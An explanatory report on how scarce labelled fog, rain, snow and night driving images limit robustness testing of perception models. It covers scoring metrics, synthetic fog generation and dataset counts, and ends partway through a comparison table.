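# Labelled driving data for fog, rain, snow and night, and how its scarcity limits robustness testing

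## Labels, weather conditions and how robustness is tested

Self-driving cars depend on perception models, programs that use sensor data to identify the road, vehicles, people and the free space ahead. Developers train these models on large collections of driving images in which people have marked the road, cars and pedestrians by hand, then test them on other images labelled the same way. Most of these images show clear weather by day. Far fewer show fog, rain, snow or night, and the supply differs from one condition to the next. Night is not weather, but it also degrades camera images, and dataset builders usually count it as a fourth adverse condition. Researchers have studied fog the most, largely because they can add it by computer to clear images that already have labels. The shortage of labelled images limits what anyone can establish about a driving system in bad weather. Researchers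 disagree about whether to record and label more real weather, generate it by computer, or test on roads and in weather chambers.

### What a perception model produces, and how testers score it

Perception models use camera images, lidar scans (distances measured with laser pulses) or radar echoes. Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues (2024) reviewed 265 datasets in *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* and found that ordinary single-lens cameras made up more than half of the sensors. Low light, rain, fog and glare degrade camera images, and fog also limits lidar. Radar works in most weather, but its output is too coarse to show an object's detailed shape, so it generally supplements the other sensors. Most weather tests therefore use camera images, and most give the model one of two tasks.

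One task is semantic segmentation, in which the model gives every pixel a class such as road, person or car. The score rests on intersection over union, or IoU: the pixels that both the model and the human label assign to a class, divided by the pixels that at least one of them assigns to it. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, write it as

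IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

True positives (TP) are pixels the model correctly assigned to the class, false positives (FP) are pixels it wrongly assigned to the class, and false negatives (FN) are pixels of the class that it missed. Cordts and colleagues add up these counts over the whole test set, ignoring pixels without a usable label, and average the resulting IoU over 19 classes to get the mean IoU (mIoU).

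An image might have 100 pixels, 90 of road and 10 of a person. Suppose a model labels 6 of the person pixels correctly, labels the other 4 as road, and labels 2 road pixels as person. The IoU is 6 / (6 + 2 + 4) = 0.50 for "person" and 88 / (88 + 4 + 2) = 0.94 for "road". The mIoU is 0.72, although the model got 94 of 100 pixels right. A model that labelled everything as road would still get 90 pixels right, but its mIoU would fall to 0.45, because mIoU weights the two classes equally. Within a class, though, large objects outweigh small ones, as Cordts and colleagues point out. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels and barely affects the score, which is a drawback when testing in fog, because fog hides distant objects first.

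The other task is object detection, in which the model draws a box around each object, names its class and attaches a confidence value. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, give the usual rule that a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. Suppose both boxes measure 10 by 10 pixels. If the predicted box is 2 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 80 pixels and the union is 120, so the IoU is 80 / 120 = 0.67 and the box counts as correct. If it is 4 pixels off, the IoU is 60 / 140 = 0.43 and the box counts as a false alarm.

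Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the model finds. Both depend on how confident a prediction must be before the tester accepts it. Lowering this confidence threshold step by step gives a curve of precision against recall, and the area under the curve is the average precision (AP). *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) traces the measure to VOC2007, an early benchmark for image recognition. The mean of the APs over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP).

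In a test set with four cars, a model predicts four boxes. In order of confidence, they are correct, wrong, correct and correct. Precision is 1 and recall 0.25 after the first box, 2/3 and 0.50 after the third, and 3/4 and 0.75 after the fourth. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) describes a common convention that takes, at each recall level, the best precision reached at that level or beyond. The AP for "car" is then the area 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.625. The last quarter of the recall range adds nothing because the model missed one car. If the AP for "person" were 0.375, the mAP over the two classes would be 0.50.

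Some researchers report mAP at the single threshold of 0.5, while others average it over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which demands much tighter boxes. Two weather results are comparable only if the testers used the same version of the score. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which describes a dataset of real fog, night, rain and snow images from Switzerland, reports both. When trained only on clear images, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored 20.8 out of 100 on the dataset's adverse images at the 0.5 threshold and 10.3 on the stricter average.

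### Two meanings of "labelled for weather"

"Labelled for weather" can mean two things, and confusing them makes the supply of test data look larger than it is. A weather tag gives the condition, such as fog or rain, for a whole image or recording. Object labels are boxes or pixel outlines that mark what is where in the picture.

*Weather and Light Level Classification for Autonomous Driving* (Dhananjaya, Ravi Kumar and Yogamani, 2021) describes a dataset labelled only with tags. The researchers, who worked at the car-parts supplier Valeo, collected 15,000 video clips in Germany over two years and took 60,000 images from them. Each image has one tag each for weather, light level and street type, but no boxes or outlines around objects. Developers can use the images to train a program to recognise rain, as the researchers intended, but not to test whether a detector misses pedestrians in the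 rain, because the labels don't record where the pedestrians are.

If images have object labels but no weather tag, a tester can score the model but cannot tell which weather condition the result applies to, and poor performance in bad weather is hidden in the overall average. Suppose 100 images in a test set of 10,000 show fog, and all the images contain about the same number of objects. A detector that found every object in the clear images and none in the foggy ones would still find about 99 percent of all objects. A weather test therefore needs images that have both a weather tag and object labels.

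BDD100K is a collection of 100,000 video clips from American drivers. In *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) tagged one frame per clip with one of six kinds of weather and one of three times of day, and had boxes drawn around ten classes of object. Only 10,000 of the clips have pixel labels. The dataset is well labelled for detection at night but poorly labelled for segmentation at night. Sakaridis and colleagues note that about 40 percent of the detection images show night, compared with 3 percent of the segmentation images.

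Annotation time explains much of this. An annotator can tag an image at a glance, whereas Cordts and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half to outline and check a single image taken in good weather. Sakaridis and colleagues spent an average of 3.3 hours on each image taken in adverse conditions. Bad weather also makes the labels less certain, since an annotator cannot outline a kerb hidden by fog. Sakaridis and colleagues report severe errors in BDD100K's pixel labels for adverse conditions, which they attribute to annotators treating those images exactly like clear ones. Their own annotators could consult a clear picture of the same spot.

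Even images with both labels seldom record how severe the condition was. Fog is usually measured by visibility in metres, but the tag "fog" covers both a thin haze and fog thick enough to blur the car ahead. BDD100K's tags give only the type of weather. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the stretches of video in which the condition was intense, which makes the test hard but does not quantify the intensity. Dhananjaya and colleagues did grade light as bright, moderate or low, but even this coarse scale caused problems. Their classifier did worst on "moderate", a level they call ambiguous.

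The lack of severity data makes test results hard to compare. A hypothetical detector that scores 55 in thin fog and 25 in dense fog would score roughly 47 on a test set that is three-quarters thin fog, and roughly 32 on one that is three-quarters dense fog. Papers would report both results as "performance in fog", and a reader could easily mistake the gap for a difference between detectors.

### The standard test

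The usual way to measure robustness is to train a model only on clear daytime images and then score it separately on each condition. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) did this with five detectors in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*. They trained each detector on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then scored it on 3,563 others and on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images. They excluded domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to new conditions using unlabelled images or a few labelled ones from those conditions, because they wanted to know how well a model performs without it.

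Two ratios express the result:

relative drop = (clear score − weather score) / clear score

share retained = weather score / clear score

For a single condition the two add up to one. An invented detector with a clear mAP of 60 might give these figures:

| Condition | mAP | Relative drop | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 54 | 10% | 90% |
| Rain | 45 | 25% | 75% |
| Snow | 48 | 20% | 80% |
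| Night | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| Mean of the four | 44.25 | 26% | 74% |

Mahin and colleagues compute the retained share from the mean of the weather scores, as in the bottom row, and call it the Weather Robustness Index. The detector in the example loses half its score at night, but its index of 74 percent looks tolerable, so the index is a poor substitute for the separate rows.

Neither ratio measures how good a detector is. In their results, Faster R-CNN retained the largest share of its clear score, 80 percent, against 75 percent for the newer YOLO11m. But its clear score was lower, and so was its mean score in the four conditions, at 45.0 against 50.9 for YOLO11m. A developer who chose by retained share would pick the detector that performs worse in bad weather. The ratios are useful for measuring how much performance a detector loses in bad weather, but the raw score is still the one to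 use when choosing a detector for a car.

Mahin and colleagues count any improvement in bad weather as a drop of zero, and three of their five detectors had a drop of exactly zero in fog. YOLO11m, for example, scored 68.8 in fog and 68.2 in clear weather. Other differences between the images are a likelier explanation than fog improving detection, since the clear images came from American drivers and the foggy ones from a different camera on Swiss roads.

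### Clear-weather benchmarks and domain shift

The field's early standard datasets contain very little bad weather. KITTI, an early benchmark with camera and lidar data, was recorded in and around Karlsruhe on five days in September and October 2011, all in daytime. In *Vision meets Robotics*, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues listed night, fog and rain among the things they hoped to record later. Cityscapes, whose 5,000 finely labelled images became a standard for segmentation, covers 50 cities, mostly German, in spring, summer and autumn. Cordts and colleagues deliberately left out adverse weather such as heavy rain and snow because they believed it needed specialised techniques and separate datasets. The decision was reasonable, but it meant that a model could lead the rankings without ever being tested in fog.

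A domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Fog and night are both domain shifts for a model trained on KITTI or Cityscapes, but much milder changes count too. When Cordts and colleagues tested a model on the Cityscapes images from the end of the year, it scored 3.8 points higher than on the whole test set, which they attributed to the softer light of cloudy autumn days. A change of country also matters. Yu and colleagues found that models trained on Cityscapes did much worse on American roads, with errors on classes as simple as sky and traffic signs.

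A fall in score can therefore have causes other than unfamiliarity with the condition. Yu and colleagues trained a detector on 30,000 daytime images. It scored 30.6 by day and 23.6 on images from other hours, a relative drop of 23 percent. When they trained the same detector on 30,000 images from those other hours, its score for those hours was 25.3. Training in the right condition recovered only 1.7 of the 7 lost points. Most of the loss seems to come from the dark images being harder for this detector whatever its training, and the relative drop does not separate that difficulty from unfamiliarity.

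The camera is another cause, and measuring its share requires clear and adverse images from the same camera. ACDC has both, because Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route again in clear daytime weather and later labelled 1,503 of the clear images. On these, an older segmentation model trained on Cityscapes scored an mIoU of 51.7, while a model of the same design trained on ACDC's own clear images scored 62.5, a gap of almost 11 points without any bad weather. On the adverse images, the Cityscapes model fell further, to 38.0, a relative drop of 26 percent. A more recent model fell from 68.4 to 56.8, a drop of 17 percent. These drops are fairer estimates of the effect of weather and darkness than any comparison across two datasets, but the match is still imperfect because the camera was in front of the windshield for the clear and night drives and behind it for fog, rain and snow.

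## Why fog was studied first

To measure the effect of bad weather alone on a perception model, a tester would want two pictures of the same street from the same camera, one in clear weather and one in bad, with every car and pedestrian in the same place. Nobody can record such a pair on a busy road, because the traffic moves before the weather changes. For fog, researchers can come close by adding computed fog to a clear photograph. The annotators' outlines from the clear photograph still fit the foggy version, so nobody has to label it again.

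Available data seems to have steered research towards fog more than any judgement about which weather matters most. The main evidence is that fog was the easiest condition to add to existing labelled images. From 2016, Cityscapes offered thousands of these, taken in clear weather, and a group in Zurich released versions with fog added. Later researchers mostly used the data that was available, and at least one team gave that as its reason.

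### The fog equation

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, worked out the method for driving images. They chose to generate fog because real foggy images are hard to collect and label. (Christos Sakaridis later led the work on ACDC.)

Fog changes the light on its way to the camera in two ways. Droplets scatter part of an object's light out of the line of sight, which dims the object, and they scatter daylight into the line of sight, which lays a pale veil over it. The standard optical model covers both:

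I = R · t + L · (1 − t)

R is the colour of a pixel in the clear image and I is its colour in fog. L is the colour of the scattered daylight, or atmospheric light. The transmission t is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera, and it falls exponentially with distance:

t = exp(−β · distance)

The attenuation coefficient β sets the thickness of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which t has dropped to 0.05, and because exp(−2.996) is 0.05,

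visibility = 2.996 / β

Fog by definition means a visibility below one kilometre, so β has to be at least about 0.003 per metre.

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands against a wall 50 metres away. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the coat has a grey level of 60 and the wall 110, a contrast of 50. With β = 0.02, the visibility is 150 metres, and t at 50 metres is exp(−1), or 0.368. If the atmospheric light is 220, the coat becomes 60 × 0.368 + 220 × 0.632 = 161.1 and the wall becomes 179.5. Both are brighter, but the contrast between them has fallen to about 18. The atmospheric light adds the same amount to both, so the contrast is multiplied by t.

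Sakaridis and colleagues generated fog at five densities. The same pedestrian would stand out from the wall by these amounts:

| β (per metre) | Visibility | Contrast at 50 m | Contrast at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 39 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 30 | 18 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 18 | 7 |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 11 | 2.5 |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 2.5 | 0.1 |

In the thickest fog, a pedestrian 100 metres away has a contrast far below one grey level, so an image that stores whole grey levels would hold no trace of them. The label would remain, so a test would count the pedestrian as missed. At a visibility of 150 metres, objects disappear in this way only beyond about 200 metres, where few labelled objects are large enough to matter.

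### From stereo depth to Foggy Cityscapes

The equation needs the clear image, the atmospheric light and the distance to every pixel. Distance is the hard part, and Cityscapes happened to supply a rough version of it. Its images come in stereo pairs, from two cameras side by side. A near object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, so a program can compute depth from the shift, the focal length and the spacing of the cameras. The resulting depth maps have large holes and severe errors, which would show up as patches of wrong fog. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore repaired them before adding any fog:

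1. The program compares each pixel in the left image with its supposed match in the right one. If the colours differ by more than 12 on the 255-point scale, it discards the depth value.
2. It divides the left image into roughly 2,000 small patches of similar colour and treats each patch as a flat surface. If at least 60 percent of a patch's pixels, and no fewer than 20, still have a depth value, it fits a plane to them.
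3. A patch with too few values borrows the plane of another patch that is close by and similar in colour. The planes fill the holes and also replace any value that lies more than 50 metres off.
4. The program converts depth, which runs straight ahead from the camera, into distance along the line of sight, and computes t for each pixel.
5. It smooths t with a filter that follows the edges in the clear image, so that the fog does not spill over the outline of a car.

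For the atmospheric light, the program picks one pixel to represent it, which should be a pixel of sky.

The procedure runs on any stereo image but does not always produce convincing fog. A sunny street, for example, keeps the sharp shadows and high contrast that real fog would wash out. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only images with an overcast sky in which the pixel chosen for the atmospheric light was labelled "sky". Of 3,475 finely labelled images, 550 met both conditions, 498 for training and 52 for validation. The researchers also added fog, without this selection, to the 20,000 Cityscapes images that have only coarse outlines. They replaced those outlines with labels that a segmentation model predicted from the clear images. The resulting collection, Foggy Cityscapes, has 20,550 scenes, but only the 550 selected ones were screened for convincing fog and have fine human labels.

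Even 550 images was a good number for 2017. ACDC's annotators later needed 3.3 hours per image, and at that rate outlining 550 real foggy images would have taken about 1,800 hours. Sakaridis and colleagues gathered 101 real foggy images for testing and labelled only 33 of them finely.

The generated images also had a known visibility in metres, which Sakaridis and colleagues used to train segmentation models at one fog density and score them at the others. Scores stayed fairly steady in computed fog up to the training density and fell in thicker fog. The repaired distance maps also let them score near and far pixels separately, which showed that training on fog helped most beyond 50 metres. Neither test would have been possible with real images tagged only "fog".

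### Why rain, snow and night resist the method

The fog equation works on each pixel separately and needs only that pixel's colour and distance, plus one value for the daylight. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) calls fog "a steady weather" because, unlike rain, it only reduces contrast with distance.

Rain leaves the labels valid, since the cars stay where they were, but it alters the picture in several ways at once. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, built a generator for it, and only the first stage resembles the fog method. Drops too distant to fill a pixel act together like fog, with a transmission of

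t = exp(−0.312 · rate^0.67 · distance)

where the rate is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and the size of the constant implies a distance in kilometres. A downpour of 50 millimetres an hour then gives a visibility of about 700 metres, clearer than the thinnest fog in Foggy Cityscapes. The part of rain that is easy to compute is therefore a minor part of what the camera sees. Tremblay and colleagues likewise describe its visual effect as less dominant, although it accounts for nearly all the drops.

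The nearer drops appear as streaks. To draw them, Tremblay and colleagues simulate the fall of every drop larger than a millimetre, choose a matching streak from a library and calculate its brightness. A drop gathers light from a field of 165 degrees, while an ordinary camera captures 70 to 100, so the program has to estimate the surroundings outside the photograph. The researchers acknowledge that this physical method leaves out wetness, reflections and clouds, so they combined it with a generative model that learns the look of wet streets from real pictures. Other groups have worked on drops on the lens or windshield, which need a separate model.

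Rain Cityscapes, a simpler rain dataset, adds streaks and haze to the clear Cityscapes images. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) uses it alongside the foggy version. The dataset doesn't include the reflections that real rain creates on the road, so it can't test how a detector handles them.

Falling snow poses much the same problem as rain. Snow on the ground is worse, because it can make the labels wrong as well as changing the picture. Fog makes a kerb fainter but leaves it in place, whereas ten centimetres of snow hide the kerb, the lane markings and the border between pavement and grass. A snowbank also adds a shape that isn't in the clear picture. A "sidewalk" outline copied from the clear image would then mark a surface that no camera could see, so someone would have to decide what the correct labels are before a model could be scored on the snowy picture.

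*NPSim* (2025) points out that outlines drawn on a daytime image also fit a computed night image of the same scene, so labels are again easy to get. The light is harder to compute. The fog equation uses a single value of L for the whole picture, an assumption that Sakaridis and colleagues say generally holds only by day. After dark, street lamps, headlights and windows light nearby surfaces by amounts that depend on distance, angle and material.

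*Sun Off, Lights On* (Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents the first physically based method for turning single daytime photographs into night ones. It came seven years after the fog method, and Sakaridis is a co-author. The program reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, estimates what its surfaces are made of, finds the lamps, switches some of them on and traces the light. Much of the data for this did not exist, so the team had to label light sources in daytime images and measure the colours of real lamps. They also had to assume that a materials model trained on indoor scenes would work outdoors, because they knew of no suitable outdoor data.

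### How Foggy Cityscapes became a standard test

Sakaridis and colleagues made their images mainly to train models for real fog. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), a team that included all three creators of the dataset, soon used the images to test domain adaptation for detectors in *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*. They trained a detector on labelled clear images from Cityscapes and unlabelled foggy ones, then scored it on foggy validation images. They made the ground-truth boxes by drawing the tightest rectangle around each existing outline in eight classes, from person to bicycle.

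One adaptation method adds small networks trained to classify images as clear or foggy from the detector's internal features. The detector is trained at the same time to produce features that make this classification fail. If its features no longer differ between clear and foggy images, what it learned from clear images should carry over to foggy ones. Adaptation raised the mAP on Foggy Cityscapes from 18.8 to 27.6.

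Chen and colleagues called Foggy Cityscapes "ideal" for studying the domain shift that weather causes, because it inherits its labels and its training and validation split from Cityscapes. There is some justification for this, since the camera, streets and traffic are identical in the two datasets and the fog therefore accounts for the whole fall in score, which is not the case when Cityscapes is compared with ACDC. *Wasserstein Distance Based Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2019) uses the same property to explain why one component of its method would help little on this pair. The component corrects for differences in the classes and positions of objects, and the two datasets do not differ in either.

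The test became popular. The 2021 survey *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* uses it as its first illustration of domain shift, and published scores kept rising. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Detection with Network Stability Analysis* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reported an mAP of 52.7, and *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions* (Wang, Shen and Lauer, 2024) reached 54.5.

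These figures overstate how much adaptation itself improved. *Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt five adaptation methods in a common framework and gave the unadapted baseline detector the same design and training settings as the adapted ones. Many published methods then failed to beat the baseline. Training settings that papers often leave unreported could change the score more than the proposed methods did. Part of the rise from 18.8 to more than 50 therefore came from better detectors and training in general.

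The standard test also uses less realistic fog than its creators recommended. In *PACF*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) follow the usual practice of using all 2,975 training and 500 validation images, at β = 0.02. Only 52 of those validation images met both of the creators' conditions for realism, an overcast sky and correct atmospheric light. Some researchers use three fog densities, which makes 1,500 validation images, so their scores are not comparable with those at β = 0.02 alone.

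Researchers keep using Foggy Cityscapes partly out of convention. Liu, Feng and colleagues compare their method with thirteen earlier ones on it, and a researcher who chose a different dataset would have to rerun those methods or give up the comparison. *FogTTA* (2026), which describes a detector that keeps adapting while in use, justifies its choice of evaluation images by citing prior work. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) extends the test to a different task, naming the kinds of object in an image without locating them. *Domain Adaptive Object Detection via Dual-Stream Bilevel-Cycle Optimization* (2026) includes it under the heading of adverse weather as the only weather test among four benchmarks, so one density of simulated fog represents bad weather as a whole.

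### Fog and steering

Among papers on driving itself, *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) states most clearly that fog was chosen because of the data. It studies models that predict the steering angle from a single camera image. A person would steer the same way with or without light fog, so the correct angle for the clear image also applies to the foggy one, just as object labels do. A large change in the model's prediction is therefore an error.

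They did not use the fog equation. They trained a CycleGAN, a generative model that learns to turn one kind of picture into another from two unmatched sets of examples. One set held about 3,700 clear driving images. The other held about 3,700 real foggy images from Foggy Zurich, a collection that Sakaridis and others had recorded around the city. A CycleGAN learns to make images that pass for real fog and that it can translate back into the original clear scene. Machiraju and Balasubramanian added a second aim, to mislead the steering model:

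steering loss = θ − |angle predicted in fog − angle predicted in clear weather|

total loss = (1 − α) · CycleGAN loss + α · steering loss

Training lowers the total loss, which the generator can reduce by pushing the two predictions apart. The researchers set the target deviation θ to 0.5 radians, about 30 degrees, and the weight α to 0.2. At α = 0.5 the generator ruined the pictures.

The researchers tested two steering models: AutoPilot, which builds on an Nvidia design, and one from Comma AI. The fog shifted AutoPilot's predicted steering angle by an average of 1.81 radians, or about 104 degrees, and Comma AI's by 1.88. After they retrained both models on the generated fog, the shifts fell to 0.17 and 0.20 radians, about 10 and 11 degrees.

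These numbers come from fog designed to mislead the models, so they are little evidence of how the models would perform in ordinary fog. AutoPilot's predictions for this fog differed by 1.09 radians on average from its predictions for CycleGAN fog made without the steering loss, so the steering loss itself had a large effect on the angle. The retrained models were tested on fog from the same generator that had made their training images, which is an easier test than fog from any other source. The realism of the images is also uncertain. Ten people compared them with real images from Foggy Zurich, and on average about 48 percent found the CycleGAN's fog real enough. The experiment does show that changes in appearance that would not confuse a person can cause large errors in a steering model's predictions.

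Machiraju and Balasubramanian chose fog "due to the availability of relevant data". They left out heavy snow and rain because they lacked datasets for them, although they expected the method to work there too. They needed unlabelled photographs, so the ease of computing fog did not directly influence their choice. But the photographs they found came from the group that had started with computed fog, so that group's earlier choice shaped theirs. The shortage they describe was also partly a matter of convenience, because BDD100K, already public at the time, includes rainy scenes that a researcher could have selected by tag.

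### Danger, dehazing and optics as explanations

If researchers had ranked driving conditions by the harm they do to perception models, night would have had a stronger claim than fog to be studied first. Tzevelekakis and colleagues note that darkness harms models for tasks such as segmentation more than fog, rain or snow does, and every road goes dark every day. Fog is dangerous to drive in, and Sakaridis and colleagues mention that an automated car must still find lanes, traffic lights and other road users in it, but this danger does not explain why fog came before the other conditions.

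The older literature on dehazing, the removal of haze from photographs, is a more plausible explanation for why fog was studied first, but it is not sufficient, because rain also had a long literature, on how drops look and how to remove them from images. Sakaridis and colleagues took the optical equation, the procedure for estimating atmospheric light and the settings of the edge-following filter from dehazing research. Dehazing researchers had also used depth maps to add synthetic fog to indoor photographs, which they used to train their own programs. They wanted clearer pictures and did not need to label pedestrians, so their images could not test a detector for road users.

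Simple optics is the strongest of the three explanations. In 2016, the labelled clear images and stereo depth in Cityscapes were as available for adding rain or darkness as for adding fog. Physical methods for adding weather to such photographs still appeared roughly in order of how hard the light is to compute, with fog in 2017, controlled amounts of rain in 2019 and night in 2024, so the labels alone don't explain the order. The fog equation was already standard in dehazing before Cityscapes existed, so it doesn't explain the timing by itself. Fog came first because it needed only the existing labels and a simple equation.

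The argument that fog was chosen because data was available is stronger for the years since then. Rain generators had existed for years when *Dual-Stream Bilevel-Cycle Optimization* used fog as its only weather test. *Source-Free Object Detection with Detection Transformer* (2025) used a ready-made dataset for fog, Foggy Cityscapes, but had to create its rainy images with a separate augmentation method, RainMix. Real images have begun to change this practice. *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026) still reports results on Foggy Cityscapes, but also tests on ACDC's real images of fog, night, rain and snow.

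## How many labelled images exist for each condition

Despite the amount of research on fog, it had nearly the fewest labelled real images of any adverse condition in 2021. The main segmentation datasets for these conditions contained fewer than 200 labelled images of fog, compared with several hundred each of night and rain. Newer datasets have closed most of that gap for pixel labels, but night still has far more images labelled with bounding boxes.

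### Real images before ACDC

In their 2021 paper on ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues counted the real images with pixel labels in earlier datasets. Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023), in *IDD-AW*, printed much the same table when they introduced a dataset of their own. The counts are:

| Dataset | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Driving | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foggy Zurich | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
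| Nighttime Driving | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark Zurich | 0 | 201 | 0 | 0 |
| Raincouver | 0 | 95 | 326 | 0 |
| WildDash | 10 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Total without BDD100K | 151 | 359 | 339 | 26 |
| BDD100K | 23 | 345 | 213 | 765 |
| Total with BDD100K | 174 | 704 | 552 | 791 |

The 95 night images in Raincouver also show rain, so they appear in both columns. The table gives totals with and without BDD100K because that dataset's pixel labels are unreliable in adverse conditions. With BDD100K included, fog has the fewest images of the four conditions. Without it, snow drops from 791 images to 26 and has the fewest, while fog has the second fewest.

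The two papers differ on one point, the night and snow counts for BDD100K. Shaik and colleagues give 765 night images and 345 snow images, while the ACDC paper gives 345 night and 765 snow. This report uses the ACDC figures. They fit the ACDC paper's statement that about 3 percent of BDD100K's 10,000 segmentation images show night, although this is hardly an independent check. Fog has the fewest images in the full total with either set of figures.

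The foggy images were also of limited use for testing a model. Sakaridis and colleagues took 51 of the Foggy Driving pictures around Zurich with a mobile phone and collected the other 50 from the web. Most show fairly light fog. Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues (2019) found 21 with dense fog in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*. For Foggy Zurich, they extracted 3,808 foggy frames from video, used a program to rank them by estimated fog density, and chose 40 with dense fog to label.

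Those 40 images contain 27 people, or 0.7 per image, compared with 7.0 in Cityscapes. Dai and colleagues explain that dense fog discourages people from travelling. With so few people in the test set, finding or missing one more changes a detector's recall for people by almost 4 percentage points.

Larger collections also contain few images of fog. Mapillary Vistas has 25,000 street images, and its makers designed it to include snow, rain and night. Dai and colleagues inspected it by hand and found about 10 images of fog. More showed mist, which is too thin to count as fog. Dai and colleagues attribute the general lack of foggy images partly to the rarity of fog and partly to the difficulty of labelling it.

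### What later datasets added

ACDC raised the number of real foggy images with pixel labels from 174 to 1,174. It has 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 of night. IDD-AW, which Shaik and colleagues recorded in India, later added 1,500 images of rain, 1,500 of fog, 1,000 of snow and 1,000 of low light, each with a matching near-infrared image. *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) added 2,500 labelled images from Switzerland. Of these, 500 show clear weather by day, 1,000 are split equally among fog, rain and snow by day, and 1,000 show night, with 250 each for clear weather, fog, rain and snow.

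Together the three datasets have 3,083 images of fog, 3,084 of rain, 3,006 of night and 2,583 of snow. These totals count 750 of the MUSES night images twice, once under night and once under a weather condition. Fog now has about as many images with pixel labels as rain and night, and somewhat more than snow. The dataset makers chose these proportions, so the totals don't show how often a car meets each condition. The three datasets come from only two countries, Switzerland and India.

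Training a model on these datasets leaves fewer images for testing it. Brödermann and colleagues reserve 750 of their 2,500 images for testing and keep the conditions in proportion, so about 175 test images show fog, 75 of them at night. Shaik and colleagues reserve about a fifth of their drives in each condition, which gives roughly 300 foggy test images. If a model was trained only on clear-weather images, testers can also use the foggy training images, since those are also new to it.

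Datasets labelled with bounding boxes are larger, but their images are spread less evenly across conditions. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) introduced one from more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe, recorded with cameras, lidar, radar and infrared sensors. Princeton University's overview page, *Adverse Weather Driving Datasets*, lists 12,000 samples from the road and 1,500 from a fog chamber, with about 100,000 labelled objects. *Enhancing Lidar-based Object Detection in Adverse Weather using Offset Sequences in Time* (2024) gives a total of 13,770 samples, which probably includes those from the chamber. Both totals cover clear weather, rain and snow as well as fog, so neither is a count of foggy images. The samples have weather tags, so a tester can pick out the foggy ones.

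Snow has its own large dataset, the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (CADC) by Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020). It provides 7,000 frames of winter driving with 3D boxes, more than twice the number of snow images in ACDC, IDD-AW and MUSES combined. But the frames come from continuous recordings, and *LiSnowNet* (2022) describes the sequences as about 100 consecutive frames long, so the dataset covers roughly 70 short stretches of road. If a detector misses a car in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next few too, so the hundredth frame of a sequence adds much less evidence than the first.

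The same caution applies to *RADIATE* (Sheeny, De Pellegrin and colleagues, 2020), which has more than 200,000 labelled road users in its radar images. At an average of 4.6 road users per image, that is at least 43,000 images, but they cover only three hours of driving, or about four images a second.

Falling snow reflects a lidar's laser and leaves false points in the scan, which some researchers write programs to remove. To score such a program, a tester needs to know which points are snow. *LIORNet* (2026) notes that CADC lacks this information. *LiSnowNet* reports that WADS, another winter dataset, labels every point with one of 22 classes, including falling snow and accumulated snow. WADS is therefore better for this task, even though it has only 1,828 labelled scans and CADC has 32,754 scans in total.

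Recording more driving in bad weather does not by itself add many labelled images. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) reduced 1.2 million frames from five cameras on one car to 156,345 by removing the trips to and from the test routes and keeping two frames a second from each camera. They labelled 750 of these by hand, 30 for each of 25 combinations of route and condition. Fog, rain and snow each have 120 labelled images, spread over campus, highway, residential and rural roads.

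A large general-purpose model, SAM3, then labelled other frames in the collection. Measured against the hand labels, SAM3's boxes reached a mean mAP of 56 on the stricter version of the metric, which averages over ten overlap thresholds. Gohari and colleagues trained a smaller detector on such labels with good results, but testing a detector against them would partly measure its agreement with SAM3's mistakes, so only the 750 hand-labelled frames should be counted as test images.

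Each combination has only 30 images, which contain on average about 127 labelled objects divided among eight classes. YOLOv8, a widely used detector, scored 53 in fog on rural roads and 17 in fog on the highway. This gap could come from the type of road, the thickness of the fog or the particular images in each set, and the samples are too small to separate these causes.

The following table compares the newer datasets. "Yes" means that the dataset includes the condition and that the total covers all the dataset's conditions together.

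| Dataset | Sensors | Object labels | Labelled total | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | camera | pixels, boxes | 4,006 adverse images | 1,000 | 1,006 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
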